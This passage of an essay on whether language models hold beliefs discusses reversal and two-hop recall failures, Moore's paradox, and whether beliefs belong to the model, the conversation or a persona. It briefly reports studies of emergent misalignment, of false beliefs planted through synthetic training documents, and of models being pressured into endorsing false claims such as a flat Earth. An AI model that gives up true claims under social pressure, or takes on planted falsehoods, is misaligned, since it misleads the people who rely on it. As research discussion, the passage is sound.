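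Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts that GPT-4 had learned in its ordinary training. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked for the child of each parent, GPT-4 gave the right name in only 33 per cent of pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. The usual comparison of 79 with 33 understates the gap, because GPT-4 had already named the parent in all 1,573 pairs. Some of the gap could have come from training not to identify private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

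"Daphne Barrington is the director" and "The director is Daphne Barrington" make the same claim, like the two sentences about Australia's capital, so reversal is not strictly an inference from one claim to another. GPT-3 seemed to believe the claim when a question named Daphne, but seemed to have no knowledge of it when a question named her film. The result of a single assent test would have depended on which question the tester chose.

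The likely cause is that these models learn by predicting text from left to right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B after A, but not predicting A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model that stores forward and reverse facts in separate blocks of weights. Training only on forward sentences leaves the reverse block at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores no higher than any wrong one, as happened with GPT-3.

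GPT-3 could reverse a fact in its prompt, but it could not recall a fact from training when given the description. When Berglund and colleagues put the sentence in the prompt, along with three worked examples, every version of GPT-3 reversed at least 96 per cent of the facts.

### Where reversal stands in 2026

Models trained in the standard way still fail the original test. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found accuracy near zero on four sets of reversed facts, though the training text had stated many other facts in both directions. Hiding words in a sentence and training the model to restore them from the words on both sides raised accuracy to between 17 and 100 per cent, depending on the model and the set of facts. Accuracy went back to zero if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

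They also looked inside the models that had learned to reverse facts. If a model had stored a single fact that it could use in either direction, its internal activity for "A is B" and "B is A" should have been similar, but it was very different. A simple classifier could not reliably distinguish the difference in activity between a fact and its reverse from the difference between that fact and another one, which in one kind of model could be unrelated. The models seem to have stored the two directions separately. The models were small, and this method would miss a more complicated connection between the two directions, but the result is another reason not to treat matching answers as evidence of one underlying belief.

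Large commercial models do much better, probably because their training text states most facts in several ways. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. For each question $q$, they collected eight answers and computed the share that were correct,

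$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. They then defined two conditions for a fact $f$:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

The set $E_f$ contains two tasks that show the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. The set $Q_f$ contains two direct questions and two reversed ones, all asked without the passage. A model has encoded a fact if it succeeds at either task in $E_f$, but it knows the fact only if it answers all four questions in $Q_f$ correctly.

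The strongest models had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. Letting it reason first cut the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference. How often people look up a subject mattered more than whether the question was reversed or reworded. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3 per cent of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6 per cent of those from the most-visited.

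When Calderon and colleagues offered the answer among four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But a model could also answer using only the forward association, by recalling where each of the four bands first played and picking the one that started at the Boardwalk. Reasoning before answering may help for the same reason, since the model can list Manchester bands and check each one. People also do this when a name is on the tip of their tongue.

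GPT-3's failure is stronger evidence against belief than GPT-5's. GPT-3 could give its information about Daphne only when the question was asked in one direction, which Schwitzgebel would probably call an in-between case. GPT-5 usually succeeds in both directions, and its remaining failures look like ordinary difficulty in remembering. Even GPT-3's failure is not decisive. Berglund and colleagues mention research showing that primates often fail to reverse what they have learned in one order, and few people would conclude from this that monkeys have no beliefs.

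### Combining two facts learned separately

If you know that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in a town called Showing, you can easily say where Russ's wife was born. This takes two steps, or hops, from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models 693 invented pairs of facts like this one. For 450 of the pairs, the training text also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine the facts. The test used the other 243. Four models, including GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and usually reached the right town if they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers at first called this the "two-hop curse", but their later experiments complicated that finding.

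Models did, at least sometimes, combine the facts when both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also sometimes succeeded when only one fact was new. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the favourite programming languages and other attributes of invented people, then asked it about those languages. It could recall over 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the old ones, and it answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly without writing anything first. It can't have memorized those answers, because the people were invented for the experiment.

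Answers about real people are harder to interpret. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues consider the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may correctly answer "United States" only because that name often occurs near hers. They therefore excluded questions where the person and the answer might have appeared together in the training text.

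*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation of why models combine new facts so badly with other facts. Shi changed facts in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, for instance by training a model to give Japan as a person's new country of citizenship. The models repeated the new facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time. But when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they often named the old country's head of state or just answered "Japan". They were right on about 30 per cent of such questions, compared with 51 to 54 per cent for the same chains of facts before the change.

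To see why, Shi measured the model's internal activity at the words "the country she is a citizen of". Write $h$ for that activity and $e$ for the activity that the original model produces when it reads the name "Japan" in a neutral sentence. The distance between them is

$$d = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

In one model, this distance was typically 0.70 before the change and 0.79 afterwards, measured at the layer where the second hop finishes using the country. Fine-tuning had taught the model to output "Japan" without bringing its internal representation of the phrase any closer to that of "Japan". When Shi only replaced $h$ with $e$, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the test rose from between 21 and 28 per cent to about 55 per cent. Training the model to reduce $d$ lowered the distance to 0.16, and the model then answered 71 per cent of the two-hop questions,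 more than it had answered with its original facts.

This is one author's work on small models, but it fits an earlier guess by Balesni and colleagues that a fact stored as something to say may not be in a form that the next step can use. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes the failures in its own test to a different cause. In that test, the second fact appears in a kind of question that training did not cover. The lower layers computed the intermediate answer correctly, but the upper layers had mostly learned to turn facts into outputs instead of reasoning with them.

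Failures like the one about Japan count heavily against belief. The model outputs that the person is Japanese while the rest of its processing still uses the old country, much as we would expect of someone who had learned to recite a line. But a fairer test than comparison with people is whether a model uses a new claim as readily as its other claims. The same models combined only about half of the facts from their original training, and it would be odd to conclude that they believed only that half.

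### Missing facts and missing inferences

A wrong answer to a two-hop question may mean that the model can't retrieve one of the facts, or that it can't combine them. A tester can usually find out which by asking for each fact separately, then repeating the two-hop question with both facts in the prompt. A model that can't retrieve a fact will get a separate question wrong but the repeated question right, while a model that can't combine the facts will do the reverse.

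Some models lack the ability to make simple inferences. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models, trained from scratch, with a prompt of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three each said that another person was born in the same year as one of these people, and the last asked for the birth year of one of the others. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Even the largest models, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, either did no better than guessing or were right about 50 per cent of the time, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of other text. The models didn't have to retrieve anything from memory, so they were failing at the inference.

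The models that Balesni and colleagues taught about Russ and Hay fit neither description. They could retrieve both facts, and Llama 3 8B could often combine two facts of this kind when both were in the prompt. But they couldn't retrieve the first fact without writing it out and use it to look up the second. Whether a model "has" a fact therefore depends partly on how the fact has to be used.

Written reasoning removes this obstacle, because once a model has written "Hay", it can read the name like any other word in the prompt. Did the model already believe that Russ's wife was born in Showing, or did it come to believe this by writing? We ask the same question about people. You have probably never considered that an elephant is heavier than a teacup, but it is natural to say you believed it all along. You probably did not already believe that 17 times 24 is 408, though you could have worked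 it out. The philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes between having a belief you are not thinking about, as with the elephant, and being disposed to form one, as with the multiplication.

The case of Russ's wife feels more like the elephant, at least to us, because we take the intermediate step so quickly that we hardly notice it. A model that must answer at once can't do the same, because it can feed an intermediate result back to its earlier layers only by writing it down. Not letting it write is a little like asking a person to answer before they have had time to think of Hay.

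This supports allowing a few lines of reasoning in a commitment test, but not counting everything the model eventually concludes as a belief. A model that needs pages of reasoning to prove a theorem from axioms it accepts didn't believe the theorem beforehand, any more than a mathematician would have. How the model will be used also matters. If it always reasons before acting, a conclusion that it reliably reaches in two short sentences will guide what it does much as a stored belief would, but that conclusion will have no effect if the model has to reply at once.

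The case is different when reasoning helps a model recall a fact, such as the one about Oasis, because there is independent evidence that the model had already encoded it. Calderon and colleagues could show this without letting the model reason. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but no more than about 20 per cent of facts that they had not encoded. No similar evidence shows that a model had already connected Russ with Showing.

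### From asserting something to believing that one believes it

Anyone who sincerely asserts "It is raining" is committed to "I believe that it is raining", even though the first does not entail the second, since it often rains without anyone knowing. This commitment is why Moore's sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", sounds absurd. The philosopher Gareth Evans noticed that people meet the commitment by thinking about the world rather than about their own minds. If somebody asks whether you believe there will be a war, you consider whether there will be one, so you give both questions the same answer.

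The experiments by Zheng and colleagues show how well models understand this connection in someone else. They added three endings to each of 200 claims, such as "The side gate is closed": "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence) and "but it isn't". When asked whether each sentence made sense if Robin said it, the 12 models as a group accepted the first ending most often, Moore's sentence less often and the contradiction least often. People gave the same ranking in an earlier study. Rewording Moore's sentence made little difference, so the models weren't just recognizing a familiar phrase.

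The models accepted Moore's sentence more often when Robin read its first half from a worksheet, but they might have accepted anything a pupil said in a classroom. To check, the researchers also had her say "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where the first half was not on the worksheet. With reasoning, acceptance of this sentence was 4 percentage points lower in the classroom, so the setting doesn't explain the earlier result. Without reasoning, it was 10 points higher, perhaps a quarter of the increase for Moore's sentence.

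The researchers then tested whether these judgments came from thinking about what a speaker would say. They described 12 situations that Robin might be in and asked each model how likely she was to utter each of four sentences. This gave them the model as speaker. Separately, they told the model what Robin had said and asked how likely it was that she was in each situation, which gave them the model as listener. If the listener works by imagining the speaker, the two should be related as follows:

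$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, S(u \mid s)$$

Here $S(u \mid s)$ is the probability that Robin utters $u$ in situation $s$, $P(s)$ is how likely $s$ is to begin with, and $L(s \mid u)$ is the listener's probability for $s$ after hearing $u$. If Robin would never say $u$ in $s$, then $S(u \mid s)$ is zero, and so is $L(s \mid u)$.

The models' inferences as listeners often didn't match their choices as speakers. In one situation, Robin has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe it is open. As speakers, Claude Haiku 5.5, the Gemma models and most of the Qwen models had her say that the gate was not closed, and ruled out "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that". As listeners, they took that sentence as a sign that she was in this situation. Without reasoning, listeners accepted 2 to 34 per cent of the situations that speakers had ruled out, depending on which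 of the four model families was tested. With reasoning, the range rose to 27 to 58 per cent. The listener matched the speaker throughout in only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

The mismatch is less damaging than it looks, because people often understand sentences they would never say themselves. They do this with small children and foreigners by working out what the speaker was probably trying to express. A listener who hears Moore's sentence has to find some explanation for it, and a sensible guess is that Robin is torn between what she saw and what she feels. The study did not test people on the same pair of questions, so we don't know how well their answers as speakers and as listeners would match.

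The models' written reasoning gives somewhat better evidence that they rely on a rule. When the sentence came without context, the models rejected it in about 70 per cent of the pieces of reasoning by citing the paradox or the principle that asserting implies believing. In none did they use Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she was entitled to say. Claude Haiku 5.5 cited the rule even in a case where Robin had good evidence that a glass walkway was safe but could not overcome her fear of it, and it rejected her sentence about half the time. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

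A model that knows what Robin's assertion implies about Robin may or may not treat its own assertions in the same way. A researcher could test this by asking a model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, then asking in a separate conversation whether it believes that Canberra is the capital. Repeating this with many claims would show whether the two answers vary together.

Some models might fail such a test because they deny having any beliefs. Suppose an assistant says that Canberra is the capital and, when asked whether it believes this, replies that an AI has no beliefs. It has in effect uttered Moore's sentence. But a few philosophers also deny that beliefs exist, and nobody concludes that they have no view about where they live. Likewise, the assistant's reply would be evidence that it doesn't think it has a belief about Canberra, but not evidence that it lacks one.

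### People who believe one thing here and another there

People are less consistent than the comparison so far suggests. The philosopher David Lewis gave himself as an example in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. In his view, he had held all three beliefs, but in separate fragments, each consistent in itself, that guided him on different occasions. He could draw conclusions within a fragment but did not combine beliefs from different fragments until he noticed the conflict.

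Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed this idea into a way of describing what someone believes. They argue that we must specify both what information a person has and what it is available for. Most English speakers can confirm at once that "dreamt" ends in "mt", but many are stuck when asked for a word with that ending. Elga and Rayo would record this in an access table, which lists the information a person can use under each condition. A similar table can describe many of the models that Calderon and colleagues tested.

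| What the model has to do | What it can produce |
|---|---|
| Say where Oasis played its first gig | The Boardwalk |
| Name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk | Nothing reliable |
| Pick that band from four names | Oasis |
| Name that band after written reasoning | Oasis |

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured an effect of this sort in people in 1983. They asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they expected to find in four pages of a novel, and the typical estimate was 13.4. Another group estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and the typical estimate was 4.7. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, so there can't be fewer of the second kind. But words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily than words with "n" in sixth place. Each group saw only one question, so no individual contradicted themselves.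 Asking a model the two questions in separate conversations is much the same test, and a researcher who does this should not judge the model more harshly than Tversky and Kahneman's subjects.

Sometimes people are even right to have inconsistent beliefs. The author of a careful book believes each of its 300 claims but admits in the preface that some of them are probably wrong. The claims and the admission can't all be true. Yet the author seems perfectly reasonable, and it would be arrogant to leave the admission out. D. C. Makinson described this as the paradox of the preface in 1965. Credences make the author's position easier to understand. If the author is 99 per cent sure of each claim, and the claims are independent of one another, the probability that all of them are true is

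$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

So the author should be about 95 per cent sure that the book contains a mistake. A model is in the same position if it answers a thousand questions firmly and also says that some of its answers will be wrong.

The preface does not excuse contradictions among a handful of claims. Whether or not claims are independent, coherent credences must satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{all true}) \ge 1 - \sum_i \left(1 - cr(p_i)\right)$$

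Suppose the Canberra model has a credence of 0.95 that Canberra is the capital and 0.95 that the parliament sits in the capital. Its credence that both are true must then be at least 0.90, which leaves at most 0.10 for a parliament in Sydney. The chance that one of the two beliefs is wrong therefore can't justify a firm answer that the parliament is there.

### When fragments would excuse anything

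A defender of the Canberra model might instead say that its beliefs are fragmented, with one fragment for questions about capitals and another for questions about parliaments. This account seems to suit language models. The information they can use often depends on the form of the question, as reversal shows, and they can often draw a conclusion they had missed when a prompt puts two pieces of information together. The model that used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve problems but rejected it in criticism would be another example.

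A tester could invent a new fragment for each answer, and then no set of answers could count against any belief. A gazetteer with a misprint would count as having two fragments of belief about Canberra, and Mrs. T would count as having had a one-sentence fragment about McKinley.

Lewis's example suggests how to prevent this. His fragments each contained many beliefs, which together guided him around Princeton, and he revised them once he noticed the conflict. A fragment in a model should likewise explain more than one answer. If the Canberra model has a fragment about parliaments, it should also put the offices of members of parliament in Sydney and send visitors there to watch a debate. When a tester shows the model its conflicting answers side by side, it should try to reconcile them. The tester should also be able to predict which conditions bring out which fragment. Calderon and colleagues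 can do that to some extent, because the direction of a question and the obscurity of its subject predict which facts a model will fail to recall. If a model's answers instead change unpredictably with each rewording, attributing them to fragments doesn't explain them.

Even when models meet these conditions, they may not keep their fragments reconciled as people can. Lewis corrected his map of Princeton, and presumably it stayed corrected. But a conversation normally doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that reconciles its answers in one conversation will start the next as divided as before unless it has some record of the correction.

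The table shows the results for each inference. People usually make all of them except the last, which they are right not to make.

| Link | What happens in models | Result | Does failure count against belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "A is B" to "B is A", with the fact in the prompt | Nearly perfect, even in GPT-3 | Carries over | Yes, if the model understands the sentence |
| The same, for facts from ordinary training | A gap of 9 points in GPT-5, or 2 with reasoning | Carries over in part | A little; it usually looks like a failure of recall |
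| The same, after standard fine-tuning in one order only | Near zero | Fails | Yes, but not decisively |
| From two facts to their consequence, with written reasoning | Usually succeeds | Carries over | Yes, if the model can state both facts |
| The same, answering at once, for facts from ordinary training | About half succeed in small models | Carries over in part | Only a little |
| The same, answering at once, for two facts learned separately in fine-tuning | No better than chance | Fails | Yes, if the model uses its other facts more readily |
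| From someone's assertion to that person's belief | Mostly recognized, apparently by applying a rule | Carries over in part | No; it concerns the model's understanding of others |
| From a model's own assertion of a claim to believing that it believes it | Judgments about Robin do not settle this | Open | Against the belief about itself, not against the claim |
| From believing each of many claims to believing that all are true | A firm model can still expect some errors | Should fail | No |

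## Whose belief it is: the model, the conversation or the character

A commitment test compares answers, and two conflicting answers count against a belief only if the same subject gave both. If one person says that astronauts have walked on the Moon and another says they haven't, neither has contradicted themselves. Lewis's conflicting beliefs about Princeton belonged to one man, but with a language model it isn't obvious who or what gave the answers.

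Suppose Anna and Ben use the same model. Anna asks whether astronauts have walked on the Moon. The model answers yes and adds that laboratories around the world hold rocks the astronauts brought back. Ben asks the model to play a sceptic about the landings, then asks the same question. The model answers no, and when he asks about the rocks, it answers that they are meteorites from Antarctica. Ben tells it to stop playing the sceptic and asks again, and it answers yes.

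### The candidates

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the possible believers. One is the trained model itself, the function that the weights define. David Chalmers rejects this candidate because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts for one set of beliefs to fit. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), agree with the last point. As interpretationists, they argue that no coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires would predict everything the model does.

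The hardware is no better a candidate for the holder of the belief, because a company may process one message of Ben's conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and the same chip may be handling Anna's conversation too.

The remaining candidate is the conversation. Goldstein and Lederman attribute beliefs to instances, each of which is a model together with the text of one conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers what he calls a thread, which survives a change of model. If a service switched models partway through Ben's conversation, as some do, then on Chalmers's view Ben would still be talking to the same thing.

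Beckmann and Butlin think that a change of model brings a new mind, because a model carries more than words from one token to the next. As it processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that it can draw on later. When Llama 3 70B predicts token 101, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier tokens. Some of this stored activity resembles a plan. Asked to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a Claude model represented "rabbit" internally before it began the second line, which steered the line towards that word. If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". This is a good argument if one is a representationalist. A dispositionalist could reply that if the second model reads the conversation and answers as the first would have, nothing that matters to belief has changed.

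The remaining candidates are personas. A persona might be a believer within one conversation only, or the same believer in every conversation where the model presents it. On the second view, a single assistant talks to Anna and Ben, and it could believe a claim in one conversation and its negation in the other if they gave it different news. Beckmann and Butlin don't think this is much stranger than a person believing different things at different times. They reserve "persona" for a stable, recurring character, such as the helpful assistant, and call shallower characters roles, which would include Ben's sceptic.

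| Possible believer | Its answers | Assent test: does it believe in the landings? | Commitment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | All of them | Yes or no, depending on the prompt | Fails if the sceptic's answers count |
| Anna's conversation | Those given to Anna | Yes | Passes |
| Ben's conversation | Those given to Ben | No, then yes | Fails if the sceptic's answers count |
| The assistant | Anna's, and Ben's last | Yes | Passes |
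| The sceptic | Ben's earlier ones | No | Passes for the belief that nobody landed |

Kripke's principle covers only sincere assent, so a tester who knows about Ben's request can discount the sceptic's answers. The trained model and Ben's conversation then pass too. Discounting answers is harder when a conversation drifts into a role that nobody asked for. The last row raises a different problem, because any competent actor can keep a character's story straight, so consistency within a role isn't evidence that anybody believes the story.

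### How deep a role goes

Testers can also challenge the claims a model makes in a role, or check whether those claims affect its other answers. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, including Charles Darwin. For each, they wrote false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model gave the character's biographical details, such as name and birthplace, 98.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then presented one of the false claims as the model's own statement and asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by the claim only 14.2 per cent of the time. When a further question depended on the claim, it reasoned from the claim 34.5 per cent of the time.

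A more thorough procedure, which also trained the model on the character's outlook and self-descriptions, raised these figures to 62.3 and 70.1 per cent. Probe scores changed less. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, the characters' false claims rose by 0.05 after the first procedure and by 0.12 after the more thorough one.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in general. In the malicious version of Llama, false claims about historical atrocities moved up by 0.28. The model defended 56 per cent of the false claims and reasoned from 82 per cent. The comparison is rough because these claims differed from the ones about aether, but it suggests that some characters affect the model more deeply than others and that an assent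 test would miss the difference.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found larger changes without any training. They replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B, including one about whether the model was conscious and one in which it came to describe itself as a god. For each yes-or-no question $q_i$, they read a probe's score $\phi$ after the factual answer $a_i^+$ and after the opposite answer $a_i^-$, and added up the differences:

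$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Each question adds to the margin the score of its factual answer minus the score of its opposite answer, so scores of 2 and −1 add 3, while scores of −1 and 1 add −2. Over each conversation, the margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but turned negative for questions about the topic of conversation. The researchers had trained the probe partly on questions asked after an instruction to give opposite answers, so the probe wasn't simply tracking the answer the model was supposed to give.

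Sturgeon and colleagues read the probe at the end of a statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read it at the model's own answer, often after several turns of conversation. The first reading may be closer to how the model treats someone else's statement, and the second to what the character would say. At least for questions about consciousness, a tester who reports what the model represents as true has to specify the conversation and the point in it where they took the reading.

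### Branching a conversation

Smolin and Wilder measured how much beliefs vary between instances of the same model given the same question. They asked a model to reason about one case, such as whether a player was the werewolf, and sampled five pieces of reasoning. They then continued each piece several times, asking for a probability. Two answers about the same case therefore shared their reasoning only if they continued the same piece. With 30 cases in each of the three domains, this gave 750 answers per domain from each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

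They calculated how much of the variation in answers about the same case came from differences between branches:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The share was typically about 0.5, but it doesn't measure how far apart the branches were. If the branches' averages have a standard deviation of 0.10, and so do the answers within each branch, the share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if both standard deviations were 0.01, though all 25 answers would then nearly agree.

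For their second, more useful measurement, they repeated their main experiment on every branch, using some of the 16 answers to predict the others. Answers from a different branch usually predicted with some success, but answers from the same branch generally did better, sometimes by a lot. So some of what predicts a model's decision about a player belongs to the model, and some to the reasoning in that conversation.

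Branches can give different estimates without being separate believers. A doctor who assessed the same patient twice, having forgotten the first assessment, might also arrive at different estimates. But a commitment test that uses separate conversations has to allow for this variation. If one branch puts a patient's risk at 30 per cent and another declines to screen anyone below 40, their answers don't conflict in the way two answers from one branch would.

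### Authors, simulations and fictional characters

Treating the sceptic or the assistant as a believer raises the question of what a persona is. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three accounts. According to realism, a model that takes on a persona really has that persona's mental states. According to simulationism, the model simulates the persona. According to fictionalism, the persona is a fictional character that the model generates, and the sceptic doubts the landings only in the sense in which Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street.

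The paper objects that realism can't explain how training would produce such mental states. This objection is convincing when applied to the sceptic, because one sentence from Ben would have had to replace the model's belief in the landings with its opposite, and another would have had to change it back. It is less convincing when applied to the assistant, because developers train the model extensively to answer as the assistant does.

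*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends a different realism, in which the character, rather than the model, has the beliefs. The character belongs to the conversation, which a user and one or more models keep going, and it counts as having beliefs because attributing them is an efficient way to predict what happens next. But we can also predict a marionette's movements by attributing beliefs to it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) suggests that the marionette still lacks beliefs because the puppeteer's mental states about its behaviour explain that behaviour. By the same reasoning, if the assistant has beliefs, the sceptic lacks them, because we can explain the sceptic's denials by the assistant's doing what Ben asked. The assistant is a puppet in this sense only if something behind it has mental states about what it should say, which is one of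 the points in dispute.

*Fictionalism about Personas* argues that simulationism, taken literally, raises hard conceptual questions, including what the model simulates. A weather simulation can be wrong about a storm because there is a storm to compare it with, but before developers trained the assistant, there was no assistant for the model to get right or wrong.

Fictionalism has trouble explaining why chatbots seem so different from simpler machines. Williams and Bayne raise this objection to a version in which users make believe that a chatbot is a speaker, since people could make believe the same about a calculator. The newer version partly escapes the objection, because a calculator doesn't generate characters. But an assistant with the right tools can book a flight, which a fictional character like Holmes can't do. A fictionalist has to say that the model made the booking, guided by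 a story about an assistant, and this again raises the question of what the model believes.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the comparison with fiction in more detail. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, that further training refines one of them, the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with this character. They think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's beliefs even if one doubts that the underlying model has any. Among other evidence, they cite a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then also gave the number of US states as 38, as if training had selected a nineteenth-century character.

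The proposal gives testers another way to explain a wrong answer. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered no, and then corrected itself. People don't often do this, so it looks like evidence against the proposal. Marks and colleagues suggest that the underlying model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who knows arithmetic and one who says no to simple questions because they may be tricks. That may be right, but if every implausible answer can be explained by the model's lack of skill as an author, it is hard to say what evidence would show that there was no character. They leave open how completely the Assistant explains a system's behaviour, including whether anything outside the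 Assistant has goals of its own.

### Training Qwen on its own mistakes

An author can know that a character is mistaken. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* uses this to test whether a model behaves like the author of its persona or like the persona itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents saying that Qwen holds a false belief, for instance that lipoic acid doesn't help a certain enzyme to work. The documents also gave the truth. An author portraying Qwen faithfully would have it assert the false claim. But if the model is Qwen and accepts the documents, it should give up the claim, because "This is false, but I believe it" is as absurd as Moore's sentence.

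The researchers asked eight questions about what Qwen believes and eight about the claim itself, repeating each four times. They did this under five system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation:

- a short one telling the model that it was Qwen;
- a long one telling it the same;
- one telling it to role-play Qwen as well as it could;
- one telling it that it was Claude;
- none at all.

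Under every prompt, the model accepted that Qwen had the false belief. It asserted the false claim more often when the prompt named it as Qwen, and most often when told to role-play. We would expect this of an author, but the effect was only moderate. The effect was smaller still for false beliefs that could harm a user, such as the belief that nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound, forms only at industrial temperatures. When the researchers put some of the documents in the conversation instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen had the belief but didn't assert the claim under any prompt.

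Some claims did not fit the pattern. A model trained on documents about Qwen's belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from space asserted this as often when told it was Claude as when told it was Qwen. It seldom asserted the false version of a claim about haemoglobin, even when told it was Qwen.

The researchers had thought a much stronger effect plausible, and they call the result negative. They conclude that the model is mostly well described as just being Qwen. The smaller effect for harmful claims partly supports this, because an author who cared only about accurate portrayal would include Qwen's dangerous mistakes too, though the harmful claims may also have been less plausible. They add that the model may treat "You are Qwen" as an instruction to behave as Qwen would. In that case, its false answers are like those of Ben's sceptic, and are weak evidence about who believes what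 when there is no instruction.

An assent test under the Qwen prompt would sometimes attribute the false belief about lipoic acid to the model. A commitment test that included both sets of questions would find a conflict, because the model asserts the claim and also accepts that Qwen is wrong to believe it. The conflict disappears if the first answer is the character's and the second is the author's, and it may also disappear if the model took the first set of questions as an invitation to perform.

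### When a model gives in

A model's answer can also change without anyone asking it to play a part. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether models could be argued out of five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. The researchers chose claims on which they thought many others depend, though the one about Madrid was the least central. They reasoned that if a claim has that role for a model, the model should keep it even when it can't answer an argument against it.

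They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They used four kinds of pressure and offered no evidence about the claim itself:

- **Doubts about knowledge:** the model only repeats its training data and can't check it.
- **Appeals to the relationship:** a friend or partner would trust the user.
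- **Use of concessions:** the model has admitted some uncertainty, so it should apply this to the claim too.
- **Criticism of its arguing:** the model always concedes a little and then finds a graceful way out.

A model counted as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment about the true one. Every model from October 2025 gave in, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the newer models resisted appeals to friendship, even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They also gave in eventually, after the user argued that they couldn't vouch for their own reasoning and, with the most resistant models, criticized how they argued.

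These results show that the models can give in, but not how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving in if it did so in any run. If a model gives in 10 per cent of the time and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one failure in five is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

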